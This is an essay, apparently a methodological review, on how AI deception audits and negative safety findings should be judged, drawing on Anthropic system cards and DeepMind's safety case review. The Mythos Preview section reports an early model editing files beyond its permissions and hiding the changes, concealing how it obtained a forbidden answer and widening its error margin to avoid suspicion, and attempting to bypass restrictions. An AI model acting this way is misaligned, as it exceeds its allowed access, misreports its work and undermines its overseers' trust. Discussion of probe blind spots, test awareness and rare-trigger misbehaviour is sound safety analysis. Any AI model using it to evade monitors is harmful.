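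A negative result also loses value over time. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* estimates how likely an island's koalas are to be free of an infection after 22 years of surveillance. At a design prevalence of 1%, the estimate was 96.5% if the yearly chance of the infection arriving was 1%, but only 38.9% if that chance was 20%. Similarly, an update could make an honest chatbot deceptive. If the auditor estimates a 3.1% chance that the chatbot is deceptive before an update, and assumes the update has a 7% chance of making an honest chatbot deceptive, her estimate rises to 9.9%, close to her starting estimate.

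### Transcripts that repeat one another

All these formulas treat the transcripts as independent. If the auditor collected ten conversations from each of 300 customers, and the chatbot tends to treat a customer the same way each time, she has learned less than 3,000 separate conversations would have told her. Kaur recommends estimating the loss with a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

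1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. With *m* = 10 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. The auditor's bound rises from 0.14% to 0.26%. Kaur cautions that putting this smaller number into the formulas gives only a rough guide, and prefers a model in which the rate varies between groups. With the same inputs, that model gives a bound of just under 0.2%.

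Reports often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to someone using the model. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred prompts and chooses each one after seeing the last reply has run one trial, because the prompts aren't independent.

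Shared blind spots weaken the result much more. A sensitivity of 0.732 could mean that every lie has a 73.2% chance of triggering a flag, or that the probe always catches 73.2% of the kinds of lie in the test and never catches the rest. Suppose the chatbot tells only one kind of lie, in 1% of its conversations. In the first case, the chance that 3,000 transcripts produce no flags is less than one in a billion. In the second, it is 26.8%, the chance that the chatbot's lies are of a kind the probe never catches. The auditor can't tell from an average sensitivity which case she faces, so she should report sensitivity separately for each kind of lie.

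The whole audit can also miss the deception if the model recognises that it is being tested, or if the deception depends on a trigger that no transcript contained, so both possibilities add to *u*.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between an elevated and an acceptable risk, given the number of trials that testers can afford. Rescoring the same results can't raise it. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts, Kaur compares a harm rate *p* with an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

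[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

The ratio for exactly one failure is 2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A clean result on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, reduces the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. For 0.1% rather than 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. When the lower rate is half the higher one, as in these examples, reducing the odds tenfold takes a clean result on 458 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

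Kaur shows that one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only below a "crossing rate", which is about (ln 2)/*n* when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. Our auditor observes only lies that the probe flags and reviewers confirm, so she can apply the same reasoning by replacing *p* with *p* × *Se*. Her crossing rate is about one lie in 3,170 conversations.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio, no confirmed lies | Likelihood ratio, one confirmed lie |
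|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 2,000 against 1 in 4,000 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 0.90 | 1.79 |

In the middle row, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, while one lie favours the higher rate by only 1.15. In the bottom row, one lie is stronger evidence than a clean result. In the top row, finding only one confirmed lie favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about 2.2 on average and the lower rate about 1.1.

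The top row shows why some of Kaur's comparisons need careful reading. The paper's leading example is a 1% rate with 520 prompts, where a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the other hypothesis only when the rate is between the crossing rate and twice the crossing rate. For our auditor, that range is from one lie in 3,170 conversations to one in about 1,580.

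The comparison also applies only to claims about how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur separately treats claims about whether the model can produce it at all. If a procedure has a 1% false positive rate, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100, but a clean result hardly changes those odds if failures would be rare even in a model that has it.

Kaur works out the ceiling only for red-team tests and leaves interpretability findings for later work. The auditor can use the formula with *u* to get a rough ceiling for her own audit. The likelihood ratio can't fall below *u*, so a clean result can reduce the odds of deception by a factor of at most 1/*u*, or 5 if *u* is 0.2.

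Whether that is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Following Kaur, suppose releasing a deceptive chatbot would do *L* times as much harm as needlessly delaying an honest one. Release is then worthwhile only if the odds of deception are at most 1/*L*. At the auditor's starting odds of 1 to 9, release makes sense if *L* is at most 9. Her clean audit raises this limit to about 31, assuming a lying rate of 0.1% and *u* = 0.2. Unlimited clean transcripts would raise it only to 45. If a wrong release would be 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, no number of clean transcripts could justify release unless she reduced *u* or had other evidence.

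### Nearly everyone who passes is honest

A negative result can look impressive simply because deception is rare. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, which records bodily signs such as heart rate during questioning. The example generously assumes an accuracy index (equivalent to AUROC) of 0.90.

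| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Others who fail | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Threshold set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the second threshold, eight of the ten spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly and 99.92% of those who pass aren't spies. The 99.92% is high because 99.9% of the workforce aren't spies. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.80, so it reduces the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. With the first threshold, the ratio is about 0.24 and the chance falls to 0.024%, but investigators have to clear 1,598 innocent people.

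Reducing false alarms can therefore make a screening programme look better while it catches fewer spies. The National Research Council cites US Defense Department figures in which only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3%, gave significant responses or information. It inferred that the department was probably using a threshold so lenient that most people who posed a serious security threat would pass the test. Yet officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion.

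The Council judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have escaped detection even if he had taken such a test three times in 15 years. If the test catches 20% of spies, as in the second row, and its errors are independent from one test to the next, a spy has a 51% chance of passing all three. If whatever lets a spy pass once always works, the chance stays at 80%. The Council therefore advised agencies not to relax other precautions for employees who had passed.

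Our auditor could make the same mistake by reporting that 99.9% of the transcripts her probe did not flag are honest. If the chatbot lies in one conversation in 1,000, the same would be true of a probe that flagged transcripts at random.

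## Judging negative findings against standards of testability

The auditor of the delivery chatbot can now publish an upper bound on how often it lies. The shop's owner, a regulator or another auditor must then decide whether to rely on her finding. Philosophers, judges and safety engineers have developed standards for when to trust a claim that nobody can check completely, and four of these standards apply to claims of absence.

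### Four standards

Popper's standard is falsifiability, which a claim meets if some possible observation would contradict it. He also preferred bold claims to cautious ones, since a claim that rules out more gives critics more ways to refute it. By that measure, "all swans are white" is a better hypothesis than "all swans in this park are white".

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks surviving tests isn't enough to support a claim, because the tests may have been easy. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that a result supports a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. She calls this kind of test severe. She later described results from tests that had little chance of finding a flaw as "bad evidence, no test". For example, if a teacher gives every pupil full marks whatever they write,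 the marks are no evidence that the pupils know the subject.

US courts need a standard for deciding which expert methods a jury may hear about. A 1923 decision excluded an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure, because scientists did not generally accept it, and many courts adopted general acceptance as their rule. The Supreme Court replaced that rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested, whether anyone has tested it, its known or potential error rate, peer review, standards for using it, and general acceptance. The evidence must also bear on the question in dispute.

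Federal judges later applied these factors to a lie detector that reads brain activity. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for health care fraud, offered brain scans as evidence that he had not meant to cheat. The trial court excluded them, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2012. Researchers had measured the method's error rate in laboratory studies, but nobody knew what it was for people with a real reason to lie. Similarly, an auditor who has tested her probe only on instructed lies doesn't know its error rate when a model lies without being instructed to.

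Safety engineers apply a fourth standard to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A confirmed lie would be a defeater because it contradicts the conclusion that the chatbot is honest. A wrongly set threshold would also be a defeater because it undermines the evidence, even if the chatbot is honest. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that outside reviewers applied to Google DeepMind's safety case, the argument succeeds only when no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

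### The claims against the standards

| Claim | Falsifiable? | Severely tested? | Tested, with a known error rate? | Defeaters answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This detector stayed at background on these transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rerunning it |
| A named kind of deception occurs in fewer than a stated share of named situations | Yes, with a refuting count | Yes, if sensitivity and sample size allow | Yes, for the kinds of lie in the test | Partly |
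| No kind of deception occurs in those situations | Yes, by one case | No | Only for the kinds in the test | No |
| No deceptive computation occurs in any state | Yes, once somebody defines the term | No | No | No |

The claim that the detector stayed at its background level meets all four standards because it is narrow. If the claim were false, rerunning the probe would almost certainly show it. Rerunning would also settle the likely objections, such as that the reading came from the wrong layer. The only error rate that matters is the false positive rate, which the auditor measured. But a judge might still exclude the finding because it doesn't bear on whether the chatbot lies.

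A claim about the rate of lying is falsifiable if the auditor states how many confirmed lies would refute it. The severity of her test depends on the probe's sensitivity and the rate she claims. The table gives the chance that her 3,000 transcripts would have produced at least one confirmed lie if the chatbot had lied at exactly the rate the claim rules out. It assumes reviewers recognise every lie the probe flags.

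| Sensitivity | "Fewer than 1 in 200" | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" | "Fewer than 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.732 | over 99.9% | 89% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 99% | 59% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 14% | 1.5% |

The same clean result is therefore good evidence for one claim and almost none for another. At either of the sensitivities she considers plausible, her audit severely tests the claim "fewer than one in 200". With a probe that catches only 5% of lies, as Goldowsky-Dill's did on trained lies, the audit would have been little better than a coin toss. Her error rates cover only the kinds of lie in her tests. She can answer some defeaters, such as an unrepresentative sample, but she can't be sure that the chatbot's real lies are as easy to detect.

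To judge how severely she tested the claim that no deception of any kind occurred in September's enquiries, we have to consider the cases of deception she was least likely to notice. Suppose the shop received 10,000 enquiries and the chatbot lied in one of them. Her random sample had a 30% chance of including that conversation, and her probe had a 73.2% chance of flagging it if it was included, so she had a 22% chance of finding the lie. Her chance of noticing a true but misleading reply was lower still, because she trained the probe on falsehoods. The probe's error rate is unknown for forms of deception that nobody has tested, and the possibility that one of them occurred is a defeater she can't answer.

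The claim that no deceptive computation occurs in any state is falsifiable once its terms are defined, but no current test of it is severe. A model could contain one deceptive state behind a trigger that no auditor would try. For the same reason, nobody knows how often an audit of the whole model would miss such a state. Unknown triggers, unread layers and forms of deception that no detector recognises could each undermine a negative finding.

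### Where the standards disagree

Popper's preference for bold claims would rank "no deceptive computation occurs in any state" highest, since it rules out the most, while Mayo's standard ranks it lowest. The two rankings are compatible because a bold claim may be worth trying to refute long before anyone has a reason to believe it. A research team can adopt the claim as a hypothesis and search for conditions that trigger deception, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs a claim that has already passed a severe test.

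*Daubert* and severity can also conflict, because a test's error rate can be known but high. The detector that asks unrelated questions has a known error rate, but it caught only about 1% of trained lies in Cooney's tests, so passing it is no evidence of honesty. A judge could consider the high error rate when deciding whether to admit the evidence, but someone who checked only that an audit reported an error rate would be misled.

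Looking for defeaters can reveal problems that a severity calculation leaves out. For example, an auditor might test the shop's chatbot severely in September, and the shop might then install a new version in October. But somebody can also list defeaters and write a reassuring reply to each one without testing anything. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion already reached.

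Severity is the most useful of the four standards for judging a negative finding, and the other three help to estimate it. A claim cannot be severely tested if no observation could contradict it. Calculating severity requires error rates, and each defeater is a way the test might have found no deception even though the claim was false.

### Explaining the flags away

The auditor's reviewers dismissed all 30 flags as false alarms. They may have been right, since an honest chatbot would also have triggered about 30 flags. But if they would have dismissed every flag no matter what the transcript said, the audit could never have found a lie.

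Semrau had three scans, and the second indicated that he was being deceptive. The scientist who ran the test suspected, perhaps correctly, that tiredness had affected the result, and repeated the scan with shorter questions. This time it indicated honesty. But nobody proposed repeating the first scan, which had found him honest, so the procedure could overturn only a finding of deception.

Auditors often have good reasons to doubt a flag. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that deception probes may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters or negative sentiment. They tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on text that was honest throughout, so every flag was a false alarm. An auditor who had to treat every flag as a lie would therefore accuse many honest models.

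How much the dismissals weaken an audit is measurable. If reviewers confirm a share *r* of the real lies that the probe flags, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is

*Se* × *r*

If *r* is zero, the procedure's sensitivity is also zero, and a clean result provides no evidence that deception is absent. The claim that it is absent is still falsifiable, because someone else could find a lie, but this audit could not have refuted it.

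To estimate *r*, a colleague can mix 20 known lies that the probe flagged into the pile without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers confirm 16, the estimate of *r* is 0.8, and the sensitivity falls from 0.732 to about 0.59. If the chatbot lied in one conversation in 200, the audit would still have had an over 99.9% chance of confirming at least one lie. With only 20 planted lies, *r* could plausibly be as low as 0.56, but the chance would still be 99.8%.

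Before anyone runs the probe, the auditor should set its threshold and write down what count would refute her claim. At a rate of exactly one lie in 200 conversations, she would expect about nine confirmed lies. She might decide that three or fewer will support her claim and 15 or more will refute it. At that rate, each of these results would occur less than 4% of the time. Any count in between would be inconclusive. She should also write down which reasons she will accept for dismissing a flag.

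Scoring choices can change a result a lot. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model replies for misalignment several times, varying the language model that did the scoring and whether a reply exactly at the threshold counted. The share they classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. An auditor who could choose these settings after seeing the results could report whichever figure suited her.

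### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners, includes several negative findings.

| Finding | What Anthropic examined | On which states |
|---|---|---|
| The model came across a forbidden answer by accident | Features from a sparse autoencoder on one layer | One database query by an early version |
| No evidence of coherent misaligned goals | Mostly behaviour, in about a dozen quick assessments | An early version, over 24 hours |
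| No clear cover-ups by the final version | Transcripts, with automated screening | Internal use |

The finding about the database query relies most directly on the absence of an internal signal. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain records containing the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features related to cheating, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active after the answer appeared, but no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query. Anthropic concludes that this suggests the model found the answer by accident.

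That is a reasonable guess, and unlike many negative findings, it comes with evidence that such features could respond in the same transcript, because they did so later. But by then the model was reasoning in writing about how to look "tight but not implausibly tight", which gave the features text about concealment to respond to. It had written nothing like that when it wrote the query. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't give the rate at which these features activate when a model hides its intention completely, so a reader can't judge how much the lack of a signal matters. If, for example, the features caught 60% of such cases and raised false alarms in 1% of innocent ones, their inactivity would reduce the odds of a deliberate search to about 40% of their previous value. The finding supports the claim that the detector stayed at background on one query, but it is weak evidence for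 anything broader.

Anthropic also used features to monitor the model during training. It sampled transcripts, recorded each chosen feature's highest activity in each one, and flagged transcripts where this value exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Using the highest value prevents a short lie from being averaged out over a long reply, but it also gives longer transcripts more chances to score highly. If 1% of honest 1,000-token transcripts exceed a threshold, and each stretch of 1,000 tokens behaves independently, nearly 10% of honest 10,000-token transcripts will exceed it.

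A pipeline built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as a story about a deceiver. Researchers read the most concerning of the remaining transcripts and found real misbehaviour, including an episode in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for the grading criteria of its task. But Anthropic's description gives no miss rate for either the features or the filtering step. Planted examples could be used to measure both. Anthropic never trained the model directly against the feature scores, which removes one reason to suspect that the model had learned to deceive without activating the features.

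The 24-hour review took place before most Anthropic staff could use the model as an agent, and it recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents. In one, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and made sure the changes wouldn't appear in the files' history. Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour because its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of real use. The review was therefore not a severe test for that behaviour.

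Yet the incidents did not refute the conclusion as Anthropic had worded it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. If so, misbehaviour should cluster where something blocks a task, which others can check. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to bypass restrictions most often when the model lacked access it needed or a tool had failed. Still, "coherent misaligned goals" is a loose phrase, and Anthropic could have made the conclusion easier to test by stating beforehand which incidents would count against it.

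Cover-ups are so rare that the size of the sample is crucial to the finding about them. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, and none by the final version. Even if the monitoring missed nothing, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts from the final version to have a 95% chance of finding a cover-up if they occurred in one in a million transcripts.

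### Answering a defeater with another test

Any safety test can be undermined if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic checked for this with an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. They applied it to one token at the start of each turn in their automated behavioural tests. In 83.0% of turns, they found no sign of test awareness in either the model's activations or its writing. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness. In internal use, the verbalizer's output suggested awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

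Those figures make the defeater less worrying, but the 83.0% is itself a negative finding from a detector. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, and reading one token could miss awareness that arises later in the turn. An auditor has to know the miss rates of both detectors to use "no awareness" as support for "no deception".

Anthropic answered another defeater more convincingly. A model that wanted to avoid detection could misbehave so rarely that a small test would probably miss it, yet still misbehave many times across the much larger number of real conversations. To test whether Mythos Preview could do this, researchers told it to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time, and sampled 4,000 replies. Without a source of randomness or advice on making one, it never took the action. If it could reliably have done so 1% of the time,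 this result would have had a probability of less than one in 10¹⁶, so this was a severe test of whether the model could follow the instruction.

The result holds only in those conditions. When the researchers suggested that the model invent a random string and use it to decide, it took the action in 18 of 4,000 replies (0.45%). They also had to assume that the model was trying to do as they asked.

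*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, observes that Anthropic's evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same problem could affect the Claude-based pipeline that filtered Mythos Preview's flags. An auditor could check by giving the same flags to a model from another developer and to human reviewers. The critique concludes that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

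### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's risk reports

The headline evidence for a more recent model is behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. In the version that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, one model ran 2,300 investigative sessions, and another scored the behaviour that the first drew out. Such an audit can support a claim about the rate of visible misbehaviour in those scenarios. It doesn't show that an internal detector stayed at its background level, and it can't rule out deception that the scoring model missed.

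An outside evaluation of Opus 5.5 did not fill this gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether the model would speed up AI research. METR says in its summary that it did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. A reader who knows only that METR examined the model before release might easily assume it had looked for deception.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* claims that unknown severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". For unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims just that the expected harm is low.

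Mayo's standard supports separating frequent misbehavior from misbehavior that follows a rare trigger. If a model misbehaved in most contexts, almost any large sample would reveal it, so a clean result would mean the model had passed a severe test for frequent misbehavior. But a model that misbehaved only after a rare trigger could easily pass the same test.

Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with its alignment assessment and three other arguments, based on its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and how it trained the models in question. The evidence about training partly answers an objection from Feakins and colleagues. They complain that developers present models as safe because they can't find problems at release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. For our delivery chatbot, the equivalent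 would be evidence that its training never rewarded it for keeping an order by misleading a customer.

The *Risk Report* also lists several possibilities that would undermine its own conclusions. Models may be better at covert action, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities may also change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. In an earlier risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic addressed a similar doubt by saying it believed the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

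Anthropic has revised its conclusion in response to evidence. In April 2026, it rated the overall risk from misaligned models "very low". By August it had raised the rating to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But the rating concerns the risk of catastrophic harm, so "low" could be correct even if a model deceived people fairly often about small things.

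### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a different kind of negative claim, about what the model is able to do. In outline, the argument ran:

1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
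3. So it can't cause severe harm in this way.

An argument from inability doesn't have to prove that the model has no bad intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the evidence for the second step came from behavioural evaluations on substitute tasks. The argument therefore supports none of the four claims of absence, since a model that is not capable enough to sabotage a company could still knowingly make false statements every day.

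The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Two of them looked for defeaters by each working through one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The reviewers praised the case for being clearer than most about its structure and possible defeaters, but found that some of the defeaters remained unresolved.

The most serious problem was in the first step. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found little support for this beyond a short comparison with human employees, and offered two counterexamples in which severe harm required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in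 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in UK losses from the CrowdStrike failure, while Knight Capital lost less than half their threshold. Both cases show that one change to an important system can cause enormous damage under ordinary oversight, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. Better tests of Gemini's stealth would not have fixed the argument, because it wrongly assumed that stealth was necessary.

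A negative finding from internals can fail in the same way if the model can deceive people without the representation the auditor looked for.

Two reviewers also asked, for each piece of evidence, whether it would be more likely if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the answers were not directly useful. An auditor with a measured miss rate can get more from the question because she can answer it with numbers.

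### What a negative finding must report

In its account of monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic identifies the layer, the flagging rule and the source of the transcripts, and warns that the analyses used early versions. These details are informative, but the account gives no sensitivity, so readers can't calculate how severe the test was. A finding that others can check needs all of the following.

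| Item | The delivery auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| The claim | In September's delivery enquiries, fewer than one conversation in 200 contained a knowing falsehood |
| The result that would refute it | 15 or more confirmed lies; three or fewer would support it; fixed before the test |
| The system | Exact model version, operator's instructions, memory and tools |
| The detector | The probe's weights, its layer, the tokens it reads and how it combines their scores |
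| The threshold | Set for a 1% false positive rate on similar honest transcripts, with the number used |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | Reported for each kind of lie, with the number of separate lies and a margin of error |
| How she knew the test lies were lies | Shop records, and the chatbot's answers when no sale depended on them |
| The sample | 3,000 conversations drawn at random, with counts by language and type of account |
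| The flags | 30, with the reason for dismissing each |
| The reviewers' own error rate | 16 of 20 planted lies confirmed |
| Forms of deception outside the test | Misleading omissions, and lies about the chatbot's own goals |
| Unanswered defeaters | Triggers that did not occur in September, and customers whom the chatbot took for testers |
| Expiry | The next change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
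| Independence | Who paid, who chose the transcripts and who could edit the report |

METR's summary is a good template for the entry on independence. In it, METR discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it.

The auditor can't publish customers' conversations, but she can let a second auditor rerun the probe on them under a confidentiality agreement. She can also publish the score of every transcript, with the flagged ones marked. Anyone could then try other thresholds and see whether her conclusion depended on the one she chose.
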